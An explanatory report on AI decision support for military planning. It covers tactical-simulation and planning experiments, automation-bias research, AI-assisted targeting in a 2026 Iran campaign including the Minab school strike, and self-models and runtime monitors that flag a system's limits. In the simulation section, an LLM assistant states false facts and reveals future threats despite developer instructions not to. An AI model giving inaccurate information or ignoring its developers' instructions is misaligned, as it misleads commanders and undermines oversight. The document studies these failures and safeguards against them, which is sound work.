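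### The CAE and Dstl experiment

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes a British experiment that measured what happened when people had an AI assistant during a simulated operation. The simulation company CAE and Dstl, the UK's defense laboratory, carried out the work.

Participants had to protect a secure site beside a waterway. They controlled a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Threats, including intruders, attacks, false alarms and environmental hazards, appeared on the map at set times. A participant could send any unit to investigate a threat, but resolving it required the right unit or combination of units, such as the security guard for a lost civilian.

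The assistant consisted of three OpenAI models:

- **The planner (o1)** wrote a plan for the whole scenario before it started, which took about two minutes. It used the mission goals, the abilities of each unit, a list of the coming threats and U.S. Army training manuals. Participants did not see this plan.
- **The adviser (o1-mini)** used that plan and a log of events to suggest the next step, such as which unit to send. It took about ten seconds.
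- **The conversational model (GPT-4o)** answered typed questions, using the output of the other two.

This arrangement let the slowest model run in advance. But none of the three models had data on where the units were, so the assistant could not identify the unit closest to a threat.

The ten participants were CAE employees without military experience. Each completed four ten-minute runs, in an order that varied to balance the effects of practice. Two runs had low demand, with five threats one after another, and two had high demand, with fourteen threats that could overlap. At each level of demand, participants had the assistant in one run but not the other, and they could ignore its advice.

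| Average result | Low demand, no assistant | Low demand, assistant | High demand, no assistant | High demand, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Time until investigation | 40.7 s | 47.5 s | 73.3 s | 73.1 s |
| Time looking at the simulation | 362.5 s | 269.1 s | 386.3 s | 312.3 s |
| Time looking at event messages | 112.7 s | 73.6 s | 92.3 s | 64.7 s |
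| Time looking at the assistant | inactive | 108.9 s | inactive | 91.8 s |
| Workload score | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |

Under high demand, participants investigated about 12 of the 14 threats without the assistant and about 9 with it. The difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. They resolved about six threats either way, perhaps because they had only one unit of each type. The average time until investigation was also almost the same, but that average excludes threats that nobody investigated.

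One reason may be that the assistant drew participants' eyes away from the map and the event messages. Eye-tracking showed that they spent about 20 percent of their viewing time on it. Its advice came as full sentences in a plain text window, so they had to read while new threats appeared. They asked it few real questions, about one per run, and otherwise mostly answered yes or no when it offered more detail.

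Overall workload scores were higher with the assistant, but this difference could be due to chance. Participants felt significantly more rushed with it. Their average trust score fell from 70.0 under low demand to 52.5 under high demand, and they rated the assistant as less reliable and less predictable. The evidence for the fall in trust is weaker than for the fall in investigations, because the researchers compared several ratings without correcting for multiple comparisons.

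The research team considered most of the suggestions credible, though it did not measure their accuracy objectively. Some answers were false. The instructions listed one unit of each type, but when a participant asked for more armed units, the assistant replied, "Yes, we do have additional Armed Units available." A commander who believed this might send the only armed unit away. The assistant also placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there is water.

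The assistant also revealed future threats to participants who asked, because the planner had read the scenario files. The developers instructed it not to, but this only sometimes worked. The leaks could have given participants an unfair advantage in the runs with the assistant, so it is more surprising that the assistant did not help them.

Ten novices doing one simple task are a narrow basis for conclusions about military staffs. Most threats required similar responses, so participants had little need for advice. Trained officers might read the suggestions faster, or know when to ignore them. Price and colleagues had also put little work into the interface, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. Software clearly helped in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, where the problems were much harder and it built whole plans.

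The result still suggests a risk for tools that add a window of text to a busy screen. Even mostly sensible advice can leave people with less time to watch the operation.

### Former planners and the invasion of Sicily

The Sicily evaluation by Turner and colleagues looked at slower planning. The agent that mapped different viewpoints identified parties that the two former planners had not considered, which led them to discuss how those parties might react.

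In March 2024, the researchers tried another agent, which suggested "decisive conditions". A decisive condition is a change in the situation, such as cutting off an island from reinforcement, that gives the commander a marked advantage or helps achieve the campaign's aims. The agent read historical documents and earlier planning products and produced a long list of suggestions. For each one, the planners could see a summary of its source text and an automatic check against guidelines for writing decisive conditions.

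The planners questioned the quality and relevance of some suggestions but found others new and useful, and the list made them examine the reasons for their own choices. The researchers conclude that the planners and the agent together produced a better set of conditions than either would have alone. They based this conclusion on observation and discussion, without a control group or independent judges.

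Some of the suggestions were weak because the agent had too little data on the central problem of the campaign and its vulnerabilities, which is where the planners would normally start. It worked mainly from the desired end state instead, and the planners found the results too deductive. Other suggestions dealt with individual battles rather than the campaign, apparently because some of the source documents did too. The planners spent extra time working out where the suggestions came from, which used up some of the time the agent had saved.

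The planners put more trust in the agent that mapped different viewpoints. The researchers suggest this was because it did an analyst's work, while the other agent did the planners' own job and followed different steps from theirs. If so, experts may be most critical of software that does their own job, which could help them catch mistakes but also lead them to reject good plans.

A commander with ten minutes to judge an unfamiliar plan would have none of the advantages these two planners had. Both belonged to the research team, had led an earlier week of planning for the same invasion, and had helped create some of the data the agents used, so they were unusually well prepared to recognize a poor suggestion. They were under no serious time pressure, and team members stood in for unfinished parts of the software that passed messages between the planners and the agents.

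### Explanations and what to show the commander

Seeing the source passages made the planners more confident in the agents' suggestions and helped them trace where weak suggestions came from. But Turner and colleagues did not test whether explanations help people find errors. That would require planting known errors in plans and comparing how many errors people catch with and without an explanation. More confidence is an improvement only if the suggestions are sound. Since people tend to trust information that fits together, a fluent explanation could make a bad plan more convincing.

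In the CAE and Dstl experiment, the assistant would explain its reasoning on request, but busy participants seldom asked for more than the next step. When someone did ask about the armed units, the assistant's answer introduced an error. An explanation is more useful if the commander can check it against another source, such as the map, the list of units or the original order.

A good presentation should therefore be brief and consist mostly of facts that the commander can check. The only valid plan for the four aircraft, which sends A and B to field X, C to Y and D to Z, might come with these notes:

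| What to show | For the four aircraft |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | There is no headwind, and no other aircraft will take the free places. |
| The constraint nearest to failing | A and D will each land with exactly ten minutes of fuel, the minimum allowed. Neither can wait. |
| How the options differ | The only alternative sends B to Y and C to X. It breaks the fuel rule, because B would land with five minutes of fuel. |
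| What would change the recommendation | If Y closes, no valid plan remains unless X can take a third aircraft. |

With these notes, the officer in charge would know to send A and D off immediately. A display that showed only "valid plan found" would give no reason to hurry.

Ordinary software can calculate most of this. It can find the constraint nearest to failing by comparing each limit with what the plan uses, and it can find what would change the recommendation by varying the assumptions and weights and rerunning the comparison. In the matrix, varying the weight on losses would show that North overtakes Center once that weight passes 1.5. A language model could put the results into words, but if it also made up the numbers, the notes would be no more reliable than the plan.

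Assumptions are harder to list, because a program can report only the ones that someone has written into its model. This is a good reason to keep the PreMortem, even a two-minute version. An officer who imagines aircraft A running out of fuel may think of a headwind that the model leaves out.

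## Reliance, automation bias and what human approval achieves

An officer who suspects a headwind still has to decide whether to use the plan. Researchers distinguish reliance, which is what a person does with a recommendation, from trust, which is what the person feels about its source. An officer who distrusts the software may follow it anyway because there is no time for an alternative. Another may trust it and still reject a plan because a scout has just reported that the bridge is down. Trust ratings, such as those in the CAE and Dstl experiment, therefore cannot show whether people use advice well.

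Reliance is appropriate when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice.

| | The commander follows it | The commander rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: a good plan goes to waste |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: a bad plan goes ahead | Appropriate rejection |

Automation bias leads to over-reliance. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discard a machine's advice even when the evidence favors it.

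In this made-up example, software offers 100 plans, of which 80 are valid and 20 are flawed.

| The commander | Valid plans approved | Flawed plans approved | Correct decisions | Flawed share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | none approved |
| Approves half at random | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Checks, with some mistakes | 76 | 8 | 88 | 9.5% |

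A commander's review reduces the share of flawed plans among those approved only if the commander rejects flawed plans at a higher rate than valid ones. Approving everything gives exactly the software's accuracy. Rejecting plans at random leaves the same share of flawed ones, so being more suspicious doesn't help by itself. A commander who rejects every plan never carries out a flawed AI plan, but has to use whatever plan the staff would have made without the software.

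Wrongly approving a plan can also have very different consequences from wrongly refusing one. Civilians may die in an air strike that should have been refused, or a crew may drown because a commander turned down a sound rescue plan.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice in a simple military task. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an airplane and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

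After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds and pictures that hid some or all of the airplane's features. In most rounds, a supposed team member then recommended an answer, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers told participants that this team member was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether each recommendation was right.

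Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on how much they already knew about the technology. Horowitz and Kahn fitted curves to the data, which give these estimates:

| Background in AI | Switching at the lowest level | Switching at the peak | Switching at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
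| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little overestimate it, and those who know a lot have learned when to question it.

This explanation is plausible, but switching is not the same as automation bias, because it includes both participants who corrected a mistake because of good advice and those who gave up a right answer because of bad advice. Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from the participants with the least confidence in their own ability. When an algorithm's advice could correct their mistakes, their accuracy rose with their background in AI, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

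The task was also very hard for most people. In the practice rounds, which had clear pictures and no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with 2.5 for guessing. People who can barely tell the airplanes apart have little reason to stick to their own answer. If wrong recommendations were as common as right ones, about half of all recommendations would have contradicted the participant's first answer. The 23 percent would then mean that people gave in nearly half the time when contradicted.

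Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable substitute for the low-ranking personnel who would do this job, but their results suggest that the two groups would differ. After advice from AI, participants who got every practice round wrong switched their answers more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. Trained personnel would presumably be closer to the second group.

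If the curve applies to soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make them rely on it more before longer experience made them more careful. The experiment cannot establish this, because the researchers measured participants' existing background instead of training them. The estimates for the most knowledgeable people also depend on very few participants, since only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions completely correctly. Horowitz (2026) still expects that automation bias may become less likely as people gain experience with AI.

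Experiments on automation bias rarely involve military tasks, so much of the evidence about soldiers comes from accidents and exercises. In 2003, two accidents involving the Patriot air defense system killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to failures in how the system tracked targets automatically and distinguished friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and partly to an established practice of leaving it on its automated settings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, study Army and Navy air defense incidents alongside accidents involving Tesla cars and Boeing and Airbus aircraft. They conclude that automation bias can cause even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, and that training, design and procedures can reduce it. The Army War College team that discovered the flaw in its AI plan thirty minutes into the game was also made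 up of officers, but nobody has shown how typical its experience was.

### Maven and the campaign against Iran

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the best-known AI tool in American military operations. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed in a March 2026 video how it identifies potential targets and moves them into a workflow for leaders to consider. According to KTVZ, Stanley said that the whole department uses it, and that people previously had to move the same information between eight or nine systems. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations.

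Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another. Most of the public evidence from the Iran campaign concerns target identification (finding things that a force might attack), which is a different job from generating a course of action.

U.S. forces used AI in the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, which began on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Choosing weapons is close to the task in DASH-2. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that U.S. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Of the reported uses, simulating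 battles is probably the closest to testing courses of action.

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a sworn statement that the Pentagon's AI chief made for a lawsuit in June. According to the statement, a government version of xAI's Grok contributed to work in Maven that helped send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, reports at least 175 deaths and attributes the strike to a U.S. "targeting error". A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

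In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission concluded that U.S. forces had targeted the building intentionally, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the military facility next door. *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story published by Ynetnews, reports that the investigators found U.S. forces had acted recklessly. These findings are compatible, because a force can aim at a building on purpose without properly checking what it is.

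Journalists have reported several possible causes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. Public information showed a school at the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that it was a military target. The Decoder, citing other outlets, writes that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. Just Security mentions reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, which would mean that somebody had reason to doubt the target even if the reviewers did not.

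AI's part in the strike remains unresolved. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Even if it did, the mistake may have come from Maven itself or from a database. Just Security notes that nobody had publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Pentagon had still not published the results in late October.

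Officials emphasize that people make the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but a human probably made the final decision on Minab.

Critics mostly question how much human approval achieves. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough. Human Rights Watch (2026) warns that decision-support systems can weaken the human judgment needed to comply with the law of war. Both sides could be right about the Minab strike, since a person may have approved it without having what they needed to stop it.

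The strike shows how a plan could fail, though it is not evidence about the quality of AI-generated plans. If a database listed the school as part of an enemy base, a planning system using it could still choose a suitable weapon, a safe route and enough fuel. The plan would then pass every check that relied on the same database.

### What a person needs in order to stop a bad plan

People usually argue that these systems are safe because the software only recommends and a person decides, so the person will stop a bad recommendation. In Task & Purpose, the retired Air Force general David Deptula says it is critical to distinguish between AI supporting and AI controlling the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

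The argument works only if the person has time to check the recommendation, has information from a different source, can recognize an error, and is free to refuse.

U.S. forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, ten times as many as they could process before Maven. That is about one target every 86 seconds, but the pace alone does not prove that the checks were hurried, because many people share such work and staffs may have prepared some of the targets long before. A hundred reviewers working twelve hours each could spend about 72 minutes on each target. Major Mahomes is in a worse position, because a decision to change the whole plan usually goes to one commander, who may have ten minutes.

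More time would not have helped reviewers who had only an outdated record of Minab, because that record showed a military site. Adding reviewers would not have helped either if they all read the same record. A useful second check has to include something that could contradict the first, such as a recent satellite image or a phone call to someone who knows the area. This can be difficult to arrange with AI planners, because the software that drafts the plan may also supply the map and summary that the commander uses to check it.

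The errors in DASH-2 were subtle enough that an officer could miss them even with all the right data on the screen. Recognizing such errors is a skill that takes practice, and officers may become worse at judging plans once they stop drafting their own. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that common tests of AI models reveal little about over-reliance, gradual loss of skill, or how systems behave under time pressure and in a military hierarchy.

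Commanders are formally free to refuse any recommendation, but a junior officer who doubts one may have to persuade a superior, who may be under pressure to act. If commanders did bypass warnings before the Minab strike, those who had doubts lacked the power to stop it. Habit can also make refusal rare. Just Security cites reporting that Israeli operators often treated recommendations from Lavender, an AI targeting system, as if they were human decisions.

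None of this shows that people would do better without AI. Crootof (2026) lists Minab with two earlier U.S. strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Joseph Votel, a retired Army general, supports using AI to help select targets because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people. Such a search might have found the school.

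A fair test would compare people using AI with people working alone, and the evidence so far is mixed. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. These results are old, and they compare the software with people instead of testing both together. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that AI had reduced it. Other changes in the war could also have increased harm, so the rise does not show that AI caused it.

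### Training, limits and staged authority

Defenders of human approval can accept much of this criticism and reply that armies can create the missing conditions. The most detailed proposal comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which studied decision-support systems for commanders at the operational level and made five recommendations. The examples in the table are made up.

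| CSET's recommendation | What it could mean for Major Mahomes's unit |
|---|---|
| Set criteria for use that depend on context and risk | The unit may use the planner for ground movement in open country, but not for attacks in a city. |
| Train operators and qualify them | Before using the planner in lethal operations, officers must pass an exam that includes finding faults in its plans. |
| Certify units regularly | The unit repeats the test every six months and after every major software update. |
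| Appoint a Responsible AI officer | One officer collects reports of problems, passes them to higher headquarters and warns the unit about known faults. |
| Record incidents and harm | The unit writes down each flawed plan it finds, including those it caught in time. |

Limits on use matter because AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Planning software may be very good at estimating how long a column will take to reach a river but poor at predicting whether the enemy will defend it. A commander could therefore let the software calculate the timetable and leave the judgment about the enemy to the intelligence officer.

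The qualification exam should test whether officers reject flawed plans more often than valid ones. An exam on how the software works would be easier to run, but could leave officers in the overconfident middle of Horowitz and Kahn's curve. The exam should include valid plans as well as flawed ones, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get full marks.

CSET's recommendations mostly help people recognize and report errors. They do less to give the commander independent information, which seems to have been the main thing missing at Minab. Central Command has tried to address this. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the command tightened its targeting procedures after the strike and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence. The Decoder describes a possible automated check that would compare targets with public services such as Google Maps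 and send any discrepancy to a person. This seems promising, since an inexpensive program can check every target and a public map is independent of the military's own database. It would help less where the public map was also out of date.

Several U.S. senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require systems to send uncertain or unusual outputs to a person for additional review. Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that AI systems used in applying force make no more errors than trained human operators. Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton want the Pentagon to study how AI affects the skills of the people who use it. Just Security mainly criticizes the bills for relying on human judgment without specifying how much time, information and independence that judgment requires.

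Another way to limit the risk is staged authority, in which a unit lets the software do more only as evidence accumulates. At first, the staff might use it only in exercises and compare its plans with their own. It could then propose supply routes during operations, where a mistake usually causes hours of delay rather than deaths. It would propose attacks only after that, and the unit would go back a stage if the results got worse. But success at one stage is limited evidence about the next. Software that has proposed a thousand good supply routes may still plan a poor attack on a defended town.

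### Rules to set before the fighting

Commanders could also decide in advance when they will stop using the software, because an officer who badly needs an answer in the middle of a battle is likely to find reasons to accept the one it gives. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context for its use, and prepare their forces to change its settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change. It warns that organizations may rely too much on such systems in extreme situations, when they are willing to take more risks.

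Staffs already prepare decisions in this way when they war-game a plan, for example by settling when to commit the reserve. Major Mahomes's rules for the planning software might read:

- Do not use an option if any unit in it last reported its position more than 15 minutes ago.
- Do not use an option near a town until someone outside the planning cell has checked the targets against a second source.
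- If nobody has finished checking an option two minutes before the deadline, keep the current plan or use a prepared branch.
- Stop using the software if three or more of its last ten plans had a serious flaw.

The last rule can work well if officers notice the flaws. Suppose 90 percent of the software's plans were valid in testing, and the staff counts the flaws after every ten plans. If the software still performs that well, each count has about a 7 percent chance of stopping it by mistake. If validity has fallen to 60 percent, perhaps because the enemy has changed tactics, the first count has about an 83 percent chance of stopping it.

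If the officers notice only half of the flaws, that chance falls to about 32 percent. The rule therefore works worst in the units that need it most, because officers who overlook flaws will also think the software is doing well. A headquarters could test for this by adding plans with known flaws to its exercises and counting how many of the flaws the staff catches.

A strict rule can also block the software when it is needed. If the enemy jams communications, every position report will soon be more than 15 minutes old, and the software will become unavailable just as the major needs a new plan. The major should therefore be able to make an exception, but if exceptions are too easy, the rule becomes another warning that a hurried commander can bypass. The unit could require a second officer to agree and record the reason, which would take less than a minute and would not depend on the radio.

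Some triggers are easy to detect, such as a report being 20 minutes old. An officer would find it much harder to notice that the enemy is fighting in a way the software has never encountered, so a rule based on this second trigger would need a system that can report its own limits.

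## What a system's model of its own functions and limits contains

A planning system can report its limits only if it has a record of them. A self-model is an explicit, usable representation within a system of what it can do, under which conditions, and how well. It is explicit if a program can look up a limit and a person can read it, and usable if the limit changes what the system does, for example by making it withhold a plan.

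The running example in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) shows how specific such a record can be. Software drives a truck full of doughnuts through a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. The record could be that the truck can avoid the gang over 80 km with 200 kg of doughnuts, at no more than 50 km/h, while the roadside sensors that track the gang are between 0 and 30 °C. This is more useful than recording that the truck can carry heavy loads safely in hot weather, because a dispatcher can compare each figure with today's trip.

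How well a system performs a function also depends on a standard that someone has to set. A truck that arrives on time nine times out of ten may be reliable enough to deliver doughnuts but not to deliver blood.

### An entry for a tool that assigns sensors

In the DASH-2 experiment, software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The table shows a made-up entry for a related function in a tool that assigns aircraft and their sensors to targets. A full self-model would have one such entry for each function.

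| Part of the self-model | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Choose an aircraft and a sensor to identify each target by a given time. |
| Preconditions | Position, fuel and working sensors of each aircraft. For infrared, a forecast of cloud and visibility. |
| Operating envelope (the range of conditions in which tests have established performance) | Up to 40 targets, day or night, flat or hilly land, forecasts up to three hours old. |
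| Expected performance by condition | Infrared, clear sky forecast: 94% of 400 targets identified if the forecast was under an hour old, 86% of 220 if it was one to three hours old. Radar, any cloud: 81% of 300. |
| Present state | Time 14:00. Weather link down since 08:00, so the forecast is six hours old. All aircraft reporting. |
| Test for leaving the envelope | Before showing a plan, and every minute afterwards, compare the age of each input with its limit and pilots' cloud reports with the forecast. |
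| Message to the user | Name the affected target, the reason and the remedy. |

Cloud blocks an infrared sensor only if it lies between the aircraft and the target, so the tool needs weather data that include the height of the cloud base as well as the amount of cloud. The data should be for the target rather than the airfield, at the time the aircraft will arrive. Fog and dust also matter, so if the forecast omits them, the entry should record the omission.

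Suppose the commander asks for sensors on Targets 3 and 5, and the six-hour-old forecast predicts clear skies. The tool then takes these steps:

1. It requests a newer forecast, but the link is still down.
2. It marks the success rate of infrared as unknown. Extending the trend from 94 and 86 percent would give a lower figure, but nobody has tested forecasts this old, and a bank of cloud may have arrived since 08:00.
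3. It looks for options that do not need the forecast. An aircraft with radar can reach Target 3, so the tool recommends it, with the 81 percent from the tests.
4. No radar aircraft can reach Target 5 in time. The tool therefore hands this target back, which means that it declines to recommend anything and returns the problem to a person with the reason.
5. When a pilot reports the cloud base, the tool updates its present state and plans Target 5 again.

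For Target 5, the commander sees one sentence:

> No tested option for Target 5: the cloud forecast is six hours old (limit three), so ask a pilot for the cloud base.

An ordinary planner can store facts about sensors, such as the rule that infrared does not work through cloud. The self-model also records that the tool's recommendations depend on a cloud forecast, and how good they are when the forecast is old. If the developers had no time to include weather, the entry should read "does not consider weather", and the tool could attach that warning to every infrared recommendation, which would have been useful in DASH-2.

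### What a self-model is not

Several other features of a planning tool resemble a self-model, and a tool can have any of them without having one.

A tool may calculate a 40 percent chance of cloud over the target, which is uncertainty about the world. If the tool has no record of how cloud affects its own recommendations, it may still choose infrared. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues use "machine self-confidence" to mean an assessment of the system's uncertainty about its surroundings and of whether its way of modeling that uncertainty, and the actions it chooses as a result, suit the task.

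A single confidence score may be only an average. A tool that succeeded in 85 percent of all its tests could display "85 percent" beside every plan, in clear weather or fog. In *Can you do this?* (2020), an instructor asks a robot how likely it is that it can dance, and after a performance the robot gives an updated probability of 0.91667. The instructor cannot tell from that number alone whether it also applies to a wet floor.

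A tool may also explain a single output, for instance by stating that it chose an aircraft because that aircraft was the nearest and had the sharpest infrared camera. The explanation can be completely accurate even if the tool has no record of how often such choices fail. Israelsen and colleagues point out that methods for explaining decisions usually assume the system is capable of the task.

The developers may state on page 212 of the manual that the tool ignores cloud cover, but the software cannot look this up while planning, and an officer with ten minutes will not read that far. Copying the manual into the software would help only if the software also compared the limits listed there with current conditions.

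A self-model does not require consciousness, the capacity to have experiences. A table of test results and a clock are enough to produce the warning about Target 5. A conscious person can also lack an accurate self-model, as a new driver may not know how much longer it takes to stop on ice. The term "self-aware" can be confusing because *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, applies it to machines that can assess whether they are able to do a job. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) uses the clearer term "functional self-awareness".

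### Performance records sorted by condition

The most direct way to build a self-model is to test the system many times, record the conditions and the result each time, and calculate a success rate for each set of conditions. During an operation, the system finds the set that matches the current situation and reports the success rate for that set.

The system should also report how many trials its accuracy figure is based on. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) gives the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car tells people from objects with 90 percent accuracy over more than 1,000 attempts in such conditions. The other is 99 percent accurate over fewer than 100 attempts. If the second car was right 98 times out of 99, its true accuracy is very probably above 95 percent, so it is still the better choice for this task.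 If it had been right ten times out of ten, its true accuracy could easily be as low as 75 percent.

Sorting test missions by condition leaves few missions in each group. Five conditions with three possible values each give 243 combinations, so 1,000 test missions would provide only about four per combination. Software can reduce this problem by identifying which conditions affect performance and grouping missions that differ only in the others.

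In *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, Planer and Sierchio (2022) describe how the defense company BAE Systems did this for a neural network that estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. They generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. A statistical program then grouped the images by the conditions that affected the network, and other models used these groups to predict how the network would perform.

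The program identified more than 95 percent of the conditions that mattered. Its performance estimates scored 80 percent for accuracy when it had to summarize only a few combinations of conditions, and 99 percent when it could use all the detail. This is a problem for a commander's display, because a sentence short enough to read in battle may leave out the condition that matters.

The researchers also grouped the network's patterns of internal activity, which they called strategies. If the network used a strategy in the dark that had appeared only in sunshine during training, it was probably making a mistake. The program predicted the network's strategy correctly 90 percent of the time. These results are good, but BAE Systems tested its own program and controlled the weather in the simulator.

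A system can keep adding to its records during operations. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* proposes that a separate program check such changes before they enter the most important parts of the self-model. Without this check, the sensor tool's software might raise its three-hour limit after a few missions that used old forecasts and succeeded by luck.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

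Performance records are of little use in conditions that nobody tested. A common way to detect such conditions is to describe each training example with a set of numbers, such as the brightness of an image or the number of units in a battle. The software then measures how far a new case is from the nearest training examples. If the distance exceeds a threshold that few training examples exceed, the software issues a warning or hands the problem back.

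Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish this from two other kinds of monitoring. Their example is a system that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. The situations in the table are made up.

| What the monitor looks for | A situation it could catch |
|---|---|
| Conditions for which nobody designed the system | It is night, and the system is for daytime use. |
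| Inputs unlike the training data | It is day, but the runway has markings that appeared in no training image. |
| Inputs on which the system is likely to fail | The image looks ordinary, but the system mistakes a road for the runway. |

A system can handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on some familiar ones, so unfamiliarity is only a rough sign of error. The system may also express confidence in a wrong answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes how a network can answer confidently when an image looks valid but the network's internal activity lacks the features its answers normally depend on. It recommends discarding such answers. For example, the landing system might ignore a position that the network calculated without detecting any runway edges.

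Monitoring single inputs can also miss gradual changes. For example, if an enemy gradually switched to moving only at night, each report of a column at night would look familiar, even though the share of such reports would be unusually high. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends also looking for shifts across many inputs, and monitoring things such as the flow of data and delays in the model.

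This makes it somewhat easier to notice that the enemy is fighting in a new way, but only if the change shows up in the data. An enemy who moves as usual while preparing a deception would not trigger a warning.

### Checking assumptions while the plan is under way

A plan can also fail because one of its assumptions stops being true. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, developed a method for detecting this. One of their tests used a robot arm that rearranged colored blocks on a table. The method works as follows:

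1. The designers list what the robot's software assumes, such as that the camera can see the table, that no blocks are missing and that the gripper works.
2. They write a small program, called a checker, for each assumption. Other checkers measure progress, such as the time since the robot last swapped two blocks.
3. The robot does the task many times under different conditions, and the software records the results of all the checkers and the time taken. For the blocks, there were 30 such runs, 20 of them with altered camera settings.
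4. During a new task, the software first estimates the remaining time under normal conditions, at about nine seconds per swap. It then finds earlier moments with similar checker results and adjusts the estimate by how far off it was on those occasions.
5. It compares the adjusted estimate with the deadline to calculate the chance of success.

In four simulated mazes, robots took longer when the checkers found more broken assumptions, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. The checkers were especially useful early in a task. In one test, the researchers degraded the camera image after a minute. The predicted chance of success fell immediately when the software used only the checkers, but took a long time to fall when it used only progress, because the robot had done so well in the first minute.

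The method did worse when the researchers damaged the robot's steering more severely than in any training run. The checkers detected a problem, but the software kept predicting success for some time. In another test, the software had no assumption checker for collisions, so the robot hit walls repeatedly before the prediction based on assumption checkers fell. Combining both kinds of checker worked best in that test.

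For the four aircraft in the airfield example, a checker could compare the distance A has covered after five minutes with the distance the plan assumed. It would detect a headwind even if the planner's model left out wind, but somebody has to think of the checker first. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex planner rests on a huge number of assumptions, that designers can't know in advance which will matter, and that checking them all could take more computing than the planning itself. This is a good argument against relying on checkers alone, but a less persuasive one against checking the ten or so assumptions most likely to ruin a plan.

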